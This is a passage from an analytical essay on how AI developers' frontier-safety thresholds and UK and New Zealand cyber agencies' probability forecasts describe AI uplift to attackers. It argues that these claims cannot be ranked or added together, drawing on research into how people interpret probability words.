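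The analysts did not use the ranks consistently. In the text, they wrote that capable states and most commercial hacking companies would gain "moderate capability uplift" in social engineering, reconnaissance and exfiltration over the next eighteen months. In the table, which covers two years, they gave the same groups moderate uplift only in reconnaissance and the higher rank of "uplift" in the other two. The different periods might explain this, but it seems more likely that the analysts used "moderate" in its everyday sense in the text.

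The entry for highly capable states under tools, "realistic possibility of uplift", gives a likelihood in a table of amounts. On the yardstick, it means a 40–50% chance of uplift, but the size of that uplift is unclear. "Uplift" could mean the second-highest rank in the key or, in its general sense, any improvement. The entry therefore can't be ranked against the "minimal uplift" of the second group in the same column. Suppose that "minimal" means a gain of 3 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success. A 45% chance of gaining 20 points would average 9 points, well above minimal, while a 45% chance of gaining 4 points would average less than 2, which is below it.

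In the NCSC's assessment, AI could generate malware that evades current security filters, but only after training on good exploit data. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states have large enough collections of malware for this. If the 40–50% in the table has the same source, it is a judgement about what data those states hold, and the NCSC may have been much surer about what AI could do with the data. The forecast should then change if better AI models need less training data, because the size of a state's malware collection would matter less.

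The NCSC qualified two of its table entries for less-skilled attackers with "from low base", meaning that a large improvement can still leave these attackers well behind the others. It judged highly capable states "almost certainly" the best placed to use AI in advanced operations, although it rated their uplift in reconnaissance and social engineering lower than that of less-skilled attackers. These judgements are compatible because uplift is the change in an attacker's ability, while being best placed depends on the resulting ability.

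Less-skilled attackers presumably start from a low base in reconnaissance and exfiltration too, but those entries lack the qualifier. Even with the qualifier, the entry for tools fits poorly with the text. The NCSC wrote that any limited uplift in malware, exploits and lateral movement would "highly likely" go only to attackers who are already capable, yet the table lists moderate uplift in tools for less-skilled attackers and only minimal uplift for the second group. The NCSC did not explain the difference, but the text may refer to advanced malware and the table to simple tools that an expert would not need help with.

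Apart from "realistic possibility", the entries give no probabilities. The text gives one for social engineering, where less-skilled attackers will "almost certainly" gain significant uplift in simple operations such as spear-phishing, which uses messages aimed at particular people. This is one of the most complete uplift claims in the documents discussed so far, because it specifies the attacker, the task, the amount of help and the likelihood, and lacks only a target and a baseline.

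The whole assessment also depends on the NCSC's assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning systems with a transformative effect on society. The NCSC warned that such a breakthrough could have large consequences for malware and zero-day exploits, but did not estimate how likely one was.

### The forecasts to 2027

The May 2025 assessment uses "uplift" as a verb, for instance in its prediction that criminals who sell AI tools as a service will "uplift (from a low base)" novices in opportunistic information gathering and disruptive operations. That prediction doesn't include the size or probability of the uplift, and the assessment has no table of uplift or ranking of amounts.

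The NCSC also changed its emphasis. In 2024, it expected AI to help attackers primarily with social engineering. In 2025, it judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development, where it had earlier expected human expertise to remain essential in the near term. Because the 2025 report has no equivalent table, readers cannot tell whether the expected uplift in tools had risen from "minimal" to "moderate" or "significant". American analysts must state how their major judgements compare with those they published before, but the NCSC wrote only that the new report "builds on" the old one.

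Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 assessment contain "almost certainly". Part of that certainty comes from how modest some of the judgements are. The first is that AI will almost certainly continue to make some "elements" of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient, and that threats will become more frequent and intense as a result. A small improvement in one element would satisfy the first half of that judgement. A forecaster who was 95% sure that AI will help attackers somewhat would publish the same sentence whether they were 30% or 80% sure that it will help attackers a great deal.

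The NCSC forecasts that AI will "highly likely" (80–90%) enhance the techniques that certain skilled attackers use to find and exploit zero-days. The forecast covers only those able to adapt AI models or build their own for exploiting vulnerabilities. The 80–90% is the probability that their techniques will improve, not that the number of zero-day attacks will rise. That number also depends on how many attackers have the required skill, how often they attack and how quickly software companies fix flaws.

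The next forecast has a condition attached. If security measures lag behind or do not change, there is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. The 40–50% is the chance of greater vulnerability given that defences fall behind. To find the overall chance, a reader would need two more figures. If c is the chance that defences fall behind, v₁ the chance of greater vulnerability when they do, and v₀ the chance when they do not, then the overall chance is

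c × v₁ + (1 − c) × v₀.

Suppose that v₁ is 45% and v₀ is 10%. If c is 60%, the overall chance is 31%, which British analysts would call "unlikely". If c is 90%, it is 41.5%, a "realistic possibility". The NCSC gives no figure for c. It expects that many systems will "almost certainly" fail to keep pace with AI-enabled threats, but these may not include the critical ones. A newspaper that reported a "realistic possibility" without the condition could therefore overstate the forecast.

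The NCSC also judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027". The 25–35% probability applies only to an attack with all three properties. A fully automated attack using only simple methods would not count, nor would an advanced attack in which a person made a few of the decisions. The NCSC does not define "advanced", and "development" could mean a laboratory demonstration or a weapon that criminals have. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" includes that year.

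"Unlikely" on this scale means a 25–35% chance, which is substantial. If the NCSC made ten separate forecasts at this level and its analysts were well calibrated, about three of the events would happen. A single automated attack before the deadline would not prove the forecast wrong, though it would be some evidence that the estimate had been too low. In the next sentence, the NCSC states without qualification that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", which does not allow for the 25–35% chance it has just given.

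This NCSC forecast comes closest in subject to a developer's threshold, because one of the two routes to OpenAI's Critical level, running novel attacks from start to finish, describes much the same thing. But OpenAI's level refers to what a model can do, while the NCSC gave a probability that such attacks would be developed. A model could reach Critical without the NCSC's event occurring, for example if the company that built it kept it away from attackers.

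Some of the NCSC's forecasts also build on each other. It judged that AI will "almost certainly" shorten the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation, which had already fallen to days, and that this will "highly likely" contribute to a greater threat to critical national infrastructure. If 80–90% is the chance of the second event given the first, the chance of both is between 76% (0.95 × 0.80) and 90%. The bottom of that range falls in the gap below the "highly likely" band. The difference is small here, but it grows with each forecast added to the chain.

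### Later forecasts and how people restate them

In June 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a lecture at RUSI, a defence and security think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's judgement that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. The 2025 assessment had used "almost certainly" for known vulnerabilities, but its forecast was that attackers would become more capable. The later forecast is that they will use the capability at scale against particular systems, which requires more to happen and so would be expected to have a lower probability. The change from "almost certainly" to "likely" therefore doesn't show that the NCSC had become less worried.

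On 3 November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review alongside *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a new assessment of current threats with projections to 2028. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, the review forecasts that a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to target the country's critical national infrastructure, such as power stations, airports and hospitals. A single such attack would make the forecast true, however little the AI contributed to the damage.

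Other documents soon changed or dropped the probability. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade association, replaces "highly likely" with "likely", which lowers the range from 80–90% to 55–75%. The headline of the NCSC's own news release, *Cyber chief*, describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", with no probability word.

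The NCSC's press notices also changed the wording of its earlier assessments. In 2024, the NCSC assessed that AI would "likely contribute to" the global ransomware threat, but it headed the press notice *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*. The headline made a stronger claim, because AI could contribute to a threat that was falling for other reasons. In 2025, the assessment mentioned "a risk" that developers would put early release ahead of security. In the press notice, the NCSC wrote that developers will "almost certainly" do so, which means a probability of at least 95%.

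Reporting on the same assessment, the technology news site Tech Monitor wrote that AI tools will "likely" improve attackers' ability to exploit known vulnerabilities, where the NCSC had written "almost certainly". It also quoted the minister Pat McFadden, who told a conference that the declassified assessment showed AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks. Most people probably learn of the forecasts from journalists and ministers, who are not obliged to use the yardstick. A reader who looked up "likely" in the official table would find a different range from the one the analysts chose.

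It is sometimes unclear whether the NCSC itself is using the yardstick. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a summary of a chapter in its annual review, calls AI "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors" and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Under the yardstick, the first phrase means there is a 25–35% chance that AI will fundamentally change what hostile states and criminals want. The NCSC may have meant only that it probably won't. PHIA tells analysts to state and explain the meaning of any probability language from outside the yardstick, but an everyday "unlikely" looks the same as the technical one.

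### Advice without a yardstick

Agencies also publish guidance and opinion without estimating probabilities. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, which is separate from the British one, published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* in April 2026, after Anthropic had reported on the hacking abilities of its model Mythos Preview. The agency writes that attackers "can" use newly found vulnerabilities at greater speed and scale. The guidance has no table of probabilities, time frame or ranking of uplift.

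The New Zealand agency attributed the main claim about Mythos Preview to the developer, writing that Anthropic says the model can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits. The agency did not judge whether this was true. It did write that other frontier models can also find vulnerabilities, but that creating a working exploit with them is not an automated process and that their safeguards can make it harder. A government reader could easily mistake the Mythos Preview side of this comparison for an independent finding.

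Most of the document is questions for senior leaders and steps for technical staff. One question is how their organisation would cope if it had to install security updates more often. The steps include updating frequently, starting with systems exposed to the internet, and dividing networks into segments. In June, NCSC New Zealand followed up with *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance for network defenders, and repeated that effective security controls are still the best defence.

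Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* summarises an article in which Horne, the head of the British NCSC, wrote that advances in frontier AI will make vulnerabilities easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit. In December 2026 the agency published Peter Haigh's blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. "Major step change" describes an amount, but it is not a level in the 2024 ranking, so a reader cannot tell whether it is larger than "significant uplift".

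## The case that the terms cannot be compared or added together

A reader also cannot tell whether the NCSC's "major step change" is larger than Microsoft's "meaningful uplift". Most pairs of published claims about cyber uplift have the same problem, which supports a general argument:

1. To compare two claims, a reader needs the same six elements from each: actor, task, target, baseline, amount of help, and how sure the author is.
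2. Published claims specify different elements and leave others blank.
3. To add claims together, a reader also needs a common unit, such as percentage points of success or dollars of damage, and the published claims do not share one.
4. Therefore nobody can rank the claims of different organisations against each other, or combine them into one estimate of how much AI helps attackers.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote the thresholds, accepts part of this argument. It admits that adjectives such as "significant" make companies harder to compare, but it thinks developers could still agree on what the word means.

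Test scores are more precise than adjectives, but they are also hard to compare. In capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, developers give the model different tools and prompts, so a higher score may reflect those rather than a better model. Developers also choose different tests. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members cite for cyber capability. Only two appear in more than one company's documents, and one of those, SWE-bench Verified, tests general programming.

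*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, makes a similar complaint, calling the High threshold for cyber "pretty vague". It also criticises the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which is more complete because it specifies the attacker and the baseline, on the grounds that it could mean enabling anywhere from 0.01% of novices to all of them to create a known threat, a ten-thousandfold range.

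### Ranks have no fixed distances

Many of the scales in this field are ordinal, meaning they rank things without fixing the distance between ranks. In a race, for example, the runner in second place may have finished a second behind the winner or an hour behind. Microsoft's levels of Low, Medium, High and Critical are ordinal, and Microsoft does not specify whether the step from High to Critical is larger than the step from Medium to High.

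This makes averaging ranks meaningless. Suppose two companies use scales with these four names. One rates Model A Medium and the other rates it Critical, while both rate Model B High. An official who wants one figure for each model has to replace the ranks with numbers, and any numbers that rise from Low to Critical preserve the order.

| Numbers for Low, Medium, High, Critical | Average for Model A | Average for Model B |
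|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 9, 10 | 6 | 9 |

The models tie in the first row, A looks more dangerous in the second, and B looks more dangerous in the third. The ratings are the same in every row, so the results differ only because the official chose different numbers. The companies' definitions give no basis for preferring one choice over another.

The real scales are even harder to combine because they have different numbers of levels. High is the lower of two levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the third of four at Microsoft. Dividing each rank by the number of levels would put OpenAI's High at 50% and Microsoft's at 75%, but that gap would only reflect how many levels each company defined.

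If both companies rate A above B, an official can still conclude that A has the higher average, as long as higher ranks get higher numbers. But when the companies disagree about the order, which is when an average would be most useful, the result can depend on which numbers the official chooses.

### Adding up three claims

If AI changes only the attacker's chance of success, the earlier formula for expected harm simplifies to

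added expected harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D,

where N is the number of attempts, p₁ − p₀ the gain in the chance of success, and D the average damage per success. Someone who wants to add up published claims needs a value of p₁ − p₀ from each.

Microsoft's High level does not supply one. "Meaningful uplift" for low-to-medium skilled attackers could describe both of the following invented cases, which both assume 10,000 attempts and $1 million of damage per success.

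| | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain | Extra successes | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.1 points | 10 | $10 million |
| Large gain | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 1,000 | $1 billion |

The attackers' chances triple in both cases, so a developer could reasonably call either gain meaningful, but the added harm is a hundred times greater in the second case. A reader who knew only that a model had reached High could not tell which case applied.

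The NCSC forecasts that AI will "highly likely" enhance skilled attackers' zero-day techniques, which means a probability of 80–90% on the yardstick. This is the chance that the techniques will improve at all, not the increase in an attack's chance of success. Using 0.85 as p₁ − p₀ would therefore be a mistake, and the formula would give 8,500 extra successes from 10,000 attempts and $8.5 billion of harm. At an 85% chance of improvement, the expected gain is 0.085 percentage points if the improvement would add 0.1 points, and 8.5 points if it would add 10, so the hundredfold uncertainty remains. The improvement might also save attackers time without making any single attack more likely to succeed.

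A statement that a developer "cannot rule out" that its model has reached a threshold is the least informative of the three. OpenAI has treated being unable to rule this out as sufficient reason to apply safeguards. Suppose a developer cannot rule out meaningful uplift to novices. The chance that the model provides it might be 2% or 90%, and the size of the gain is as unclear as in Microsoft's case. A 2% chance of a 0.1-point gain gives an expected gain of 0.002 points, while a 90% chance of a 10-point gain gives 9 points, 4,500 times as much.

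Even if each claim had a figure, adding the figures could count the same harm twice. The NCSC's forecast covers all AI systems, so it already includes whatever help skilled attackers get from Microsoft's models. The same can happen with two companies' models. If each model alone raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 15%, both companies can truthfully report a gain of 10 points. But a novice with access to both may still have a 15% chance, because the second model gives the same help as the first. The gains can be added only if each is measured from the level reached with the one before, as in a rise from 5% to 15% with the first model and then from 15% to 18% when the second becomes available.

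### What people understand by probability words

Researchers have measured how people interpret probability words, which gives some idea of how much meaning a vague term loses between writer and reader. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes an early failure at the US Board of National Estimates, where Kent served. In March 1951 the board wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and Kent said about 65%. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds, as had his staff. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

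Kent proposed five bands of probability, each with its own term. His colleagues never adopted them as a standard, and he found other groups using the same words on their own scales. Photo-interpreters wrote "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". Scales still conflict. The table of scales in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "highly likely" as more than 90% in NATO's 2016 guidance, but the phrase means about 80–90% in a British assessment.

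Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. It counted a term as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Highly likely" met that standard, with an agreed range of 75–95%, but only 49% of analysts were that close to the most common answer for "serious possibility". Policy officers also tended to choose lower numbers than analysts, so warnings may have seemed weaker to their readers than to the analysts who wrote them.

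Wark also asked about words for amounts, which are closer to the adjectives in developers' thresholds. Respondents agreed less on these than on the common probability words. Thirty-four percent thought that no number could express "a significant portion", and the most common answer among the rest was 20–50%. The results for "substantial" were almost the same. The survey asked American officials in the 1960s about portions, not improvements, so it does not show what AI developers mean by "significant". Still, it suggests that people who agree fairly well on "highly likely" may not agree on "significant uplift".

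Experts in the same field may disagree about the meaning of words they use every day. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 19 professional avalanche forecasters gave probabilities for "likely" that ranged from 8% to 64%, and for "very likely" from 28% to 90%. Their average for "likely" was 48%, close to the 50% average of 112 people who use the forecasts, but someone reading a single forecast depends on what that particular forecaster means by the word.

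Official definitions do not help much if readers don't know them. In EU medicine leaflets, words such as "common" and "rare" have official numerical ranges. In one experiment described in the review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, 120 patients taking statins estimated the risk of a side effect. Those who read "common" estimated 34% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number estimated 8%. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%.

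Printing the range beside the word makes a large difference to how people interpret it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 924 members of the public, more than half of them in Australia. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports, each with a term from the official American scale, and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of what the writers meant. One group saw only the word. The other groups could click a link to the full scale, move the mouse over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets after the word. The researchers measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one.

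Their measure penalised precise answers. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, although that range lies within the official 55–80%. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reanalysed the data with a measure that gives such an answer full marks.

| What participants saw | Overlap (Wintle and colleagues) | Overlap (Mandel and Irwin) | Best estimate within the official range (Wintle and colleagues) |
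|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range beside the word | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Printing the range beside the word works best on all three measures, though how bad the misunderstanding looks depends on the measure. The link helped less, partly because more than half of the participants who had it never clicked it. Many readers of a published assessment probably don't look up the yardstick either when it is on a separate page.

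Another remedy is to fit the scale to the way people already use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales from people's own interpretations of the words. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones of US intelligence, UK Defence Intelligence and the UN's climate panel.

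Neither remedy makes it much easier to combine several judgements. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 213, 201, 26 and 343 people, including intelligence analysts. Participants averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. They were more accurate with single numbers such as 0.75 than with words, but in the largest experiment, ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 gave no advantage over words. A printed range can therefore help a minister understand one forecast without helping them work out what four forecasts imply together.

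Some writers also have a reason to be vague. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) asked people to report probabilities to strangers online, and asked academics to report the size of research findings to government policymakers. Participants with an incentive to persuade used imprecise language strategically. The study did not include AI developers, but a company that wants to release a model has a similar incentive when it decides whether to call the model's help "material".

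These experiments only partly support the argument. They show that readers can misunderstand even an official term by a wide margin, but also that showing readers the definition removes much of the misunderstanding. This remedy is not yet available for developers' adjectives because they have no official range.

### Undefined terms and different quantities

The argument conflates two problems. Some terms are hard to compare only because nobody has defined them. "Meaningful", "significant" and "material" all describe an amount of help, and developers could make them comparable by defining each as a figure. If Microsoft defined "meaningful" as a gain of at least 5 percentage points and Amazon defined "material" as at least 10, Amazon's word would require more. The two thresholds would still differ in the attacker and the task, but the adjectives would be on the same scale.

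Other terms measure different things, and no definition would put them on one scale. The NCSC's "highly likely" is well defined, but it is a probability, while "meaningful uplift" is an amount. To connect them, an analyst would need a model of how a gain in ability leads to the event the NCSC forecast, including how many attackers get the gain and how defenders respond.

Tests of automation and tests of uplift also measure different things. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates cyber operations. Suppose a model never completes an attack by itself but raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 50% by advising at every step. It would score zero on an automation test while providing 45 percentage points of uplift. A clearer definition of "automating" would not fix this, because the automation test measures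 only what the model does alone.

People confuse different quantities even when both have official terms. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments on how readers interpret likelihood and analytic confidence, with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts. Statements of low or high confidence mainly moved readers' estimates up or down, when they should mainly have changed how wide a range readers considered plausible. The analysts made the same mistake as the other participants. A reader who sees "High" in an OpenAI announcement and "highly likely" in an NCSC forecast could similarly confuse them, although the experiments did not test that.

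Developers and governments could make the adjectives they use easier to compare by agreeing on definitions, but this would not make it possible to add a capability level to a probability.

### Comparisons that survive

The argument is right that the published claims do not add up to a total, but it goes too far in ruling out ranking. Two claims can be ranked without all six elements if one could not be true without the other also being true.

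For example, a model that reached OpenAI's Critical level by one route would probably also cross Amazon's threshold. That route requires a model that can develop zero-day exploits for hardened systems by itself. Amazon's moderately skilled attacker, given the necessary tools, could ask such a model to find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. This would cross Amazon's threshold unless public tools could already do the same. Amazon does not define "material", but going from being unable to do something to being able to do it is material on any reasonable reading.

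The reverse is not true, since a model could help a trained person find vulnerabilities without being able to work alone. This route to Critical is therefore stricter than Amazon's threshold, even though the two companies describe different things. The other route to Critical, carrying out new attack strategies from a high-level goal, does not imply Amazon's threshold, because a model might do that with stolen passwords and known flaws without ever finding a new vulnerability. If OpenAI announced that a model was Critical without specifying the route, readers could not tell whether it would meet Amazon's threshold.

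Neither route implies Meta's Cyber 2 outcome, which depends on whether defenders find and patch the flaws first. Readers therefore have to check each pair of thresholds separately, and cannot assume that the developer with the most alarming label has the strictest threshold.

The same reasoning works for probabilities. If one event cannot happen without another, the second must be at least as likely as the first. The NCSC judged it "unlikely" (a 25–35% chance) that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks would be developed by 2027. The chance of fully automated attacks of any kind by then must therefore be at least 25%. It could be far higher, because simple attacks are easier to automate.

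A "cannot rule out" statement on one scale can also imply one on another. If OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached Critical by the zero-day route, then under the same assumptions about access and public tools, it also could not rule out that the model had crossed Amazon's threshold, though the probability would still be unknown.

An analyst can sometimes put an upper limit on the total added harm without knowing p₁. No attacker can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the gain per attempt cannot exceed 1 − p₀. Suppose criminals already succeed in 70% of their attacks on unpatched routers, and each success causes $10,000 of damage. AI can then add at most 30 percentage points, so over 1,000 attempts it could produce at most 300 extra successes and $3 million of added harm, unless it also led to more attempts or greater damage. The limit is much less useful for a novice attacking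 a hardened target, because the novice almost never succeeds without AI and the gain could be anything from zero to nearly 100 points.

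## The case that different wording is harmless or useful

Even if the published claims do not add up to a total, this may do little harm. Developers may mean nearly the same thing by different words, or the wording may differ because the documents were written to answer different questions. Loose wording may even help by leaving room for judgement. The Frontier Model Forum, individual developers and governance researchers each argue for parts of this case, though no single author makes all of it.

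### Agreement on two dangers

The Frontier Model Forum finds that cyber thresholds typically include some version of two dangers: a model that significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. The Forum sees an "emerging consensus" on these dangers, which would make the choice between "material" and "meaningful" minor.

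Some researchers outside the Forum divide the danger the same way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, which tests models from companies including ByteDance, Google and xAI, distinguishes "uplift risk", where AI assists human attackers, from "autonomy risk", where AI agents carry out the attacks. This is only weak evidence of independent agreement, because the researchers may have taken the distinction from the developers.

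The table below checks the Forum's claim against its six members' thresholds, as worded in January 2026.

| Developer | Helps non-experts mount sophisticated attacks | Carries out whole attacks alone |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Partly: the attacker is moderately skilled | No: it automates only the work on vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic (removed February 2026) | Possibly: no attacker specified | Yes, if "automate" means the whole attack |
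| Google DeepMind | Possibly: no attacker specified | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Yes, in Cyber 1 |
| Microsoft | Yes, in High and part of Critical | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Not mentioned | Yes, in one route to High and one to Critical |

Only Microsoft clearly describes help for non-experts, and only Meta and OpenAI clearly describe autonomous attacks. Anthropic's wording, since removed, could cover both.

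Some thresholds fit neither idea well. Amazon's moderately skilled attacker knows less than a professional but far more than a novice. Meta's Cyber 3 outcome concerns fraud, which may require neither technical expertise nor a break-in. Microsoft's Critical level includes help for a well-resourced expert, who may still direct every step. The Forum wrote that thresholds "typically" include the two ideas, so these exceptions do not refute it, but they mean the consensus is narrower than it sounds.

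A model that can run a whole attack by itself also helps novices, who only have to start it. Meta and OpenAI therefore don't need a separate novice threshold to cover such a model, and Microsoft's High level would probably cover it too.

But the implication does not hold in reverse. A model that can coach a novice through a destructive attack but cannot complete one alone could reach Microsoft's High level without reaching Meta's Cyber 1, because a person still does part of the work. If the attack relied on known vulnerabilities, the model would not reach Amazon's threshold either. The companies' agreement about extremely capable models does not extend to less capable ones, and a threshold is most useful for deciding about a model near it.

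The Forum's own wording also varies, describing the second danger as an attack with no human intervention in one passage and as a system that can "automate, or scale up, portions or the entirety" of an attack in the next. Amazon's threshold fits the looser version, because finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is a portion of an attack. An ordinary programming assistant that helps a criminal write code faster might fit it too. More companies agree with a description when it is looser, but readers learn less from it about when those companies would act.

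OpenAI has restated its High level in a similar way. Its framework requires automation, but in a blog post about preparing for such models, OpenAI wrote that High includes models that can "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". One could argue that the difference is harmless because OpenAI treats the two versions as equivalent. But the coaching model, which would not meet the framework's version, might meet the one in the blog post.

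Agreement is broader on a third point, the discovery of zero-days. The Forum notes that nearly every company treats it as a major marker, and five of the six, all but Google DeepMind, mention new vulnerabilities or zero-days somewhere in their thresholds. But Amazon's threshold requires this ability, Microsoft's gives it as an example, and OpenAI's treats it as one of several ways to meet the threshold. The companies largely agree on what is dangerous, but not on how much of it should trigger action.

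They also keep changing their thresholds. In April, two months after the Forum's comparison, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement for the company's framework. The replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. Any agreement among the six therefore needs to be checked again when one of them revises its framework.

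### Different questions

One argument is that these documents don't need to use the same terms because they serve different purposes. A developer sets a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, a testing body reports what a model did under specified conditions, and an intelligence agency estimates what attackers will do.

Suppose a model breaks into eight of ten simulated networks. Its developer rates it High and gives access only to vetted defenders, while an agency judges it "unlikely" that criminals will use such a model within a year. The test result, the rating and the forecast can all be correct. A single shared rating would hide either the agency's forecast, if the rating were "high", or the test result, if it were "low".

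Developers need more than one kind of threshold even within a single framework. The Frontier Model Forum describes two. An "enabling capability threshold" identifies an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. An "acceptable deployment threshold" then determines whether the model is safe enough to release with safeguards in place. To apply the second, developers consider what the model can do, how well the safeguards work, and how resilient society is.

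Suppose a model without safeguards raises novices' chance of success by 10 percentage points. If safeguards prevent 95% of those novices from getting any help, the average gain falls to 0.5 points. The model has crossed the first threshold, but the company may still reasonably conclude that the protected version is acceptable. A single rating would make it hard to tell a dangerous model with strong safeguards from a model that was never dangerous.

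A company's staff may find a level clear enough if they know what it requires them to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to real-world impact. Developers' risk thresholds are often implicit in their responses, such as restricting access or delaying a release. An employee can carry out these responses without knowing how much harm the level represents.

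The best objection is that people outside the company have to combine the claims anyway. An insurer that sells cyber cover to hospitals needs to estimate how often attacks will succeed and what they will cost. Developers' levels, test results and official forecasts all bear on that estimate. If developers and agencies do not explain how their claims relate, the insurer has to invent a conversion, knowing less about the model than the developer does and less about attackers than the agency does. A minister deciding how much to spend on defences is in the same position.

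Separate publications do not necessarily give officials a good overall picture. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, argued in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, that the latest models' cyber abilities followed a long-standing trend and should not have surprised anyone. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the top score on a programming benchmark would reach 87% within a year, and the leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026. Yet he said policymakers' awareness of the trend was relatively low. He did not blame the vocabulary for this, and recommended stronger information-sharing between companies and government, focused on meaningful signals rather than volume.

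The purpose of frameworks has also changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, distinguishes two functions. A framework can help a company learn and refine its own practices, and flexible wording may be appropriate for that. It can also let regulators and the public hold the company to account, which requires commitments that outsiders can verify. Lawmakers increasingly rely on the second function, so wording that suited a company's engineers now has to serve regulators as well. The EU's code of practice sets criteria that signatories' frameworks must meet, and California can fine a developer for violating its own framework.

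The argument from purpose best explains why a developer's level should not look like an intelligence forecast, but it is a much weaker defence of the differences between developers. Amazon's "material" and Microsoft's "meaningful" both describe the help that triggers further action, so a difference of purpose can't explain why the words differ.

Different purposes do not always require different units. A river gauge reading, a flood forecast and the water level at which engineers close a barrier can all be in metres. The engineers still know which number is a measurement, which is a prediction and which is a trigger.

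### Room for judgement

The third argument is that developers should not replace judgement with a fixed rule, because no single test can settle whether a model is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that they decide on the basis of several evaluations and other sources of evidence, considered together. Each kind of test has its own weakness:

- In capture-the-flag exercises, the model receives a specific objective, which a real attacker may not have. It may also have seen published solutions during training.
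- In cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, there are often no defenders trying to stop the model.
- On public benchmarks, strong models may all score so highly that the results no longer separate them.

Combining tests can help a great deal. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 20%. Models with the ability pass a certain kind of test 90% of the time, and models without it pass 30% of the time. After one pass, the estimate rises to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%. After passes on three independent tests of this kind, it is about 87%.

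The calculation also shows why developers can't simply count passes. If the model had seen the solutions to all three tests in training, the second and third passes would add little evidence. Someone has to judge how independent the tests are, and that judgement is hard to write into a threshold in advance.

Fixed scores can also go out of date. Cybench is a set of hacking tasks that Amazon, Anthropic and Meta have cited. According to Meserole, Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every task. A company that had defined its highest level by a Cybench score could no longer use that score to distinguish Mythos from a much stronger successor. A fixed score would also give the company a reason to tailor its testing to the score, for instance by choosing a weak setup that keeps a model just below the threshold.

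*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case about regulation. It recommends starting mainly with high-level principles, such as a requirement that advanced AI systems be safe and secure, because the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking.

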